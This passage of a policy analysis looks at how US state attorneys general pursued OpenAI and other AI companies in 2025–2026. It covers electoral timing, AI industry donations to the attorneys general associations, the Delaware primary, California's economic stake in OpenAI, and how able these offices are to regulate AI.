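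If elections were the main motive, attorneys general who face voters should have been more active than those who don't. The seven states where voters do not elect the attorney general are Alaska, Hawaii, Maine, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Tennessee and Wyoming.

| Action | 43 states that elect | 7 states that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the August 2025 letter | 35 (81%) | 7 (100%) |
| Signed the December 2025 letter | 33 (77%) | 5 (71%) |
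| Sued OpenAI by early December 2026 | 12 (28%) | 0 |

Whether a state elects its attorney general made no clear difference to who signed the letters. Judges appointed Skrmetti, who led the first one. The lawsuits fit the electoral explanation better, since all 12 states that sued elect their attorney general. But the suits are few, and 12 states picked at random would all be ones that do so about 13% of the time. Eight of the 12 also acted together, so the suits do not represent 12 separate decisions.

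The timing gives more reason to suspect electoral motives, though they don't easily explain every lawsuit. Nine states sued OpenAI in the three weeks before the election of 3 November 2026, including Texas, whose attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate. But two of the nine, Montana and West Virginia, had no election for attorney general that year, and California and Oregon sued about two weeks after the vote, too late to help any candidate.

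Paxton lost, and Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa, Kansas and Texas, three of the states that had just sued OpenAI. NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026) quotes Adam Piper, who runs the Republican Attorneys General Association, as calling the election the party's worst since 1974. He blamed the unpopularity of other Republicans. In an election like that, it is hard to tell from the results whether voters liked the lawsuits.

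### What the leaders said they were protecting

Skrmetti spoke almost entirely about children. He thought AI could "radically reshape our world for the better", but called innovation that hurt children "a plague".

Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, sued OpenAI to protect the public from its tests. He dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and said the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*. His explanation suits a lawsuit because a court can more easily hold a company responsible for its decisions than for a machine's behaviour.

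James Uthmeier, Florida's Republican attorney general, went further than Rob Bonta, his Democratic counterpart in California, by citing warnings about losing control of AI in his request to halt new models. Party affiliation therefore does not explain which attorneys general worried about catastrophe.

Kwame Raoul of Illinois, a Democrat, worked on both child safety and the wider risks of AI. He also considers the attorney general's office a check on the federal government. After the 2026 election he said attorneys general would keep "a critical role in protecting our republic", referring to the federal government, not AI. Many Republicans who joined him on child safety would not have joined him in checking the federal government.

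### Money for both parties

Companies under investigation by state attorneys general gave money to the party groups that work to elect those officials. *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026) reports that companies developing AI models gave more than $2 million to the Democratic and Republican attorneys general associations between the start of 2025 and mid-2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Google gave $250,000 to each association, Meta $200,000 and Amazon $125,000. Giving equally to both suggests that the companies wanted a hearing from whoever won, rather than to influence the elections.

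Some gifts were awkwardly timed. OpenAI first donated to the Democratic group, giving $75,000, in April 2025, while two Democrats, Bonta and Jennings, were reviewing its restructuring. Elon Musk's xAI gave the same group $25,000 in May 2026, while xAI was suing Bonta over a training-data law and Bonta was investigating Grok. Two days later, Anthropic gave the Republican group $250,000. Neither group answered Moore's questions.

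There is little sign that the money bought leniency. OpenAI gave the Democrats another $125,000 in March 2026. Three months later, a coalition led by New York's Democratic attorney general subpoenaed the company. OpenAI had also given the Republicans $75,000 in 2025, but Republican Florida was the first state to sue it. The amounts are also small relative to the groups' income. By their own figures, the two parties' organisations raised $57 million in 2025, so even $2 million spread over a longer period would equal about 3.5% of that year's total.

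Some of the increase may also be a return to normal. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft stopped or reduced their gifts to Republican and Democratic groups for the 2022 elections and then resumed them, according to The Guardian's *Top US firms that backed Voting Rights Act donate to groups* (2026).

Much larger sums went to super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Leading the Future, a $140 million network, wants one federal policy on AI. Its main funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta also prepared to spend $65 million on candidates in state elections. According to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026), Public First Action, which defends the states' power to regulate, had raised $80 million by June 2026, and its largest known donor was Anthropic.

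The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that the AI companies stress their independence from these networks, although the networks broadly share the views of the companies linked to them. Most of the known spending was on races for Congress or state legislatures. This focus makes sense for anyone who wants to change the rules, because legislators write AI laws and attorneys general enforce them.

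### The Delaware primary

Delaware was an exception. In August 2026 The Statehouse Fund, a new group that had received $525,000 from Public First Action, began a $500,000 campaign to support Jennings in the Democratic primary for attorney general. Anthropic reported giving Public First Action $40 million since February, but *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its donations could not be used to influence any candidate's election. Public First Action also had other donors and does not have to name them, so outsiders cannot tell whose money reached Delaware.

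The advertisements do not appear to have mentioned AI. One presented Jennings's lawsuits against the Trump administration as a sporting match, with a ringside bell. The ad campaign was large for such a small state. Jennings's own campaign had spent or still held about $475,000, and that of her main challenger, the civil rights lawyer Dwayne Bensing, about $125,000.

Bensing accused her of "cozying up" to companies she should regulate and argued that OpenAI's new structure was less safe than the old one. Her campaign manager, Carter Gramiak, called this "cornball rhetoric" and described The Statehouse Fund as a pro-regulation group that probably liked her support for guardrails on AI. He cited the conditions she had obtained from OpenAI as evidence of that support.

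Michael Houghton, a lawyer who had done limited work for OpenAI, was also spending about $150,000 to support Jennings through a separate group. He said that she had been a friend for more than 25 years, that OpenAI had given his group nothing, and that he had no part in the restructuring talks.

Jennings won the Democratic primary on 15 September with 61,191 votes, or 71.18%, against two opponents, according to CoastTV's *Kathy Jennings wins Democratic Primary for Delaware Attorney General*. As an incumbent with the party's backing, she would probably have won without The Statehouse Fund. She won a third term in November.

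Anthropic supports state regulation, so its allies had a principled reason to help Jennings. It also competes with OpenAI and could benefit if she watches that company closely. The money cannot explain her review of OpenAI, which began almost two years earlier, or the conditions of 2025. A better test of its influence would be whether she treats Anthropic as firmly if its models cause harm. Her subpoena to OpenAI, reported in November, does not show whether she would.

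### California's stake in OpenAI

Bonta had a different possible conflict, because a state that wants a company to stay has some reason not to demand too much of it. The California memorandum records the jobs OpenAI provides in the state and commits the company to keeping its headquarters there, and neither point has much to do with whether a charity is using its assets properly.

A lot of money was at stake by 2026. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. (The newspaper puts California's share of all US venture capital at about 90%, but also says the state received three times as much as all the others combined, which would be 75%.) According to budget projections, the AI boom helped turn a state deficit of billions of dollars into a surplus.

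Delaware had no headquarters to keep, yet it accepted nearly the same safety conditions as California, so California's terms do not look unusually lenient. The comparison is rough, though, because the two states worked together and Delaware had its own reason to be careful, since it would not want to frighten away the roughly 2 million companies that operate under its corporate law.

The headquarters promise may have made it easier for Bonta to be strict later, because OpenAI could no longer threaten to leave without breaking its word. In November 2026 he sued the company, although the state budget had come to depend more on the AI boom. The lawsuit counts against the suspicion that he would protect OpenAI whatever it did. It is weaker evidence about the 2025 terms, because blocking the restructuring could have endangered OpenAI's funding, while the lawsuit mainly threatens the way it tests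 models. Bonta also sued after he had won re-election and the attack had made inaction embarrassing. There is no direct evidence that he accepted weaker safety terms in exchange for jobs.

### Are attorneys general fit for the job?

One objection is that attorneys general lack the staff. Delaware's office has about 250 lawyers and more than 500 employees, according to WHYY's *Kathy Jennings wins third term as Delaware attorney general*, but it prosecutes nearly all crimes in the state and advises every state agency, so it can spare few people for AI companies. Offices can also lose experience at an election. Schatz, Barnes and colleagues report in *'If you run, we'll chase'* that more than a dozen new attorneys general were due to take office in January 2027.

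Attorneys general can reply that they pool their work, hire outside experts and often win against larger opponents. By Nolette's count, Democratic attorneys general won 83% of their cases against the first Trump administration, and Republican ones won 74% of theirs against the Biden administration. But those cases were mostly about the limits of federal power and needed little engineering knowledge. An attorney general can use a company's emails to prove that it lied about its testing. Deciding what tests the company should run is much harder, as the eight states showed when they demanded proof of alignment that nobody knows how to provide.

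Companies also complain about conflicting demands. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told Jenkins that it was very difficult to protect people and encourage innovation "on a state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion". States had enacted about 109 AI laws in 2026 by mid-July, according to a New York University count that Moore cites. But legislatures passed those laws, and the attorneys general partly avoided conflicting demands by sending companies one joint list.

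Their requests could still clash. Eleven states signed both the December 2025 letter, which asked for safety tests before release, and the August 2026 letter, which told OpenAI to stop one type of internal test. OpenAI could satisfy both by testing in a more secure environment. Different court orders in 12 states would be a more serious problem for the company, but no judge had issued one by early December.

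The objection to pressure by letter is that it is unfair, because a company accused in public by 42 officials has no judge to turn to and may give in to avoid a lawsuit it would have won. William Tong of Connecticut, president of the National Association of Attorneys General, advised companies to understand what motivates attorneys general, and added, "if you run, we'll chase". Still, no company publicly accepted the 16 demands of December 2025, so companies were evidently able to resist the letters. They can also challenge formal orders and laws in court, as xAI did when it sued Bonta over the training-data law. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law while that case continued.

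The objection is stronger against the OpenAI agreements, which no judge approved. A court protecting a charity's assets would have had little reason to order OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California. Bonta could get that promise because OpenAI needed to close its deal, though the company had good lawyers and was free to refuse. He also published the memorandum, so voters could see what he had asked for.
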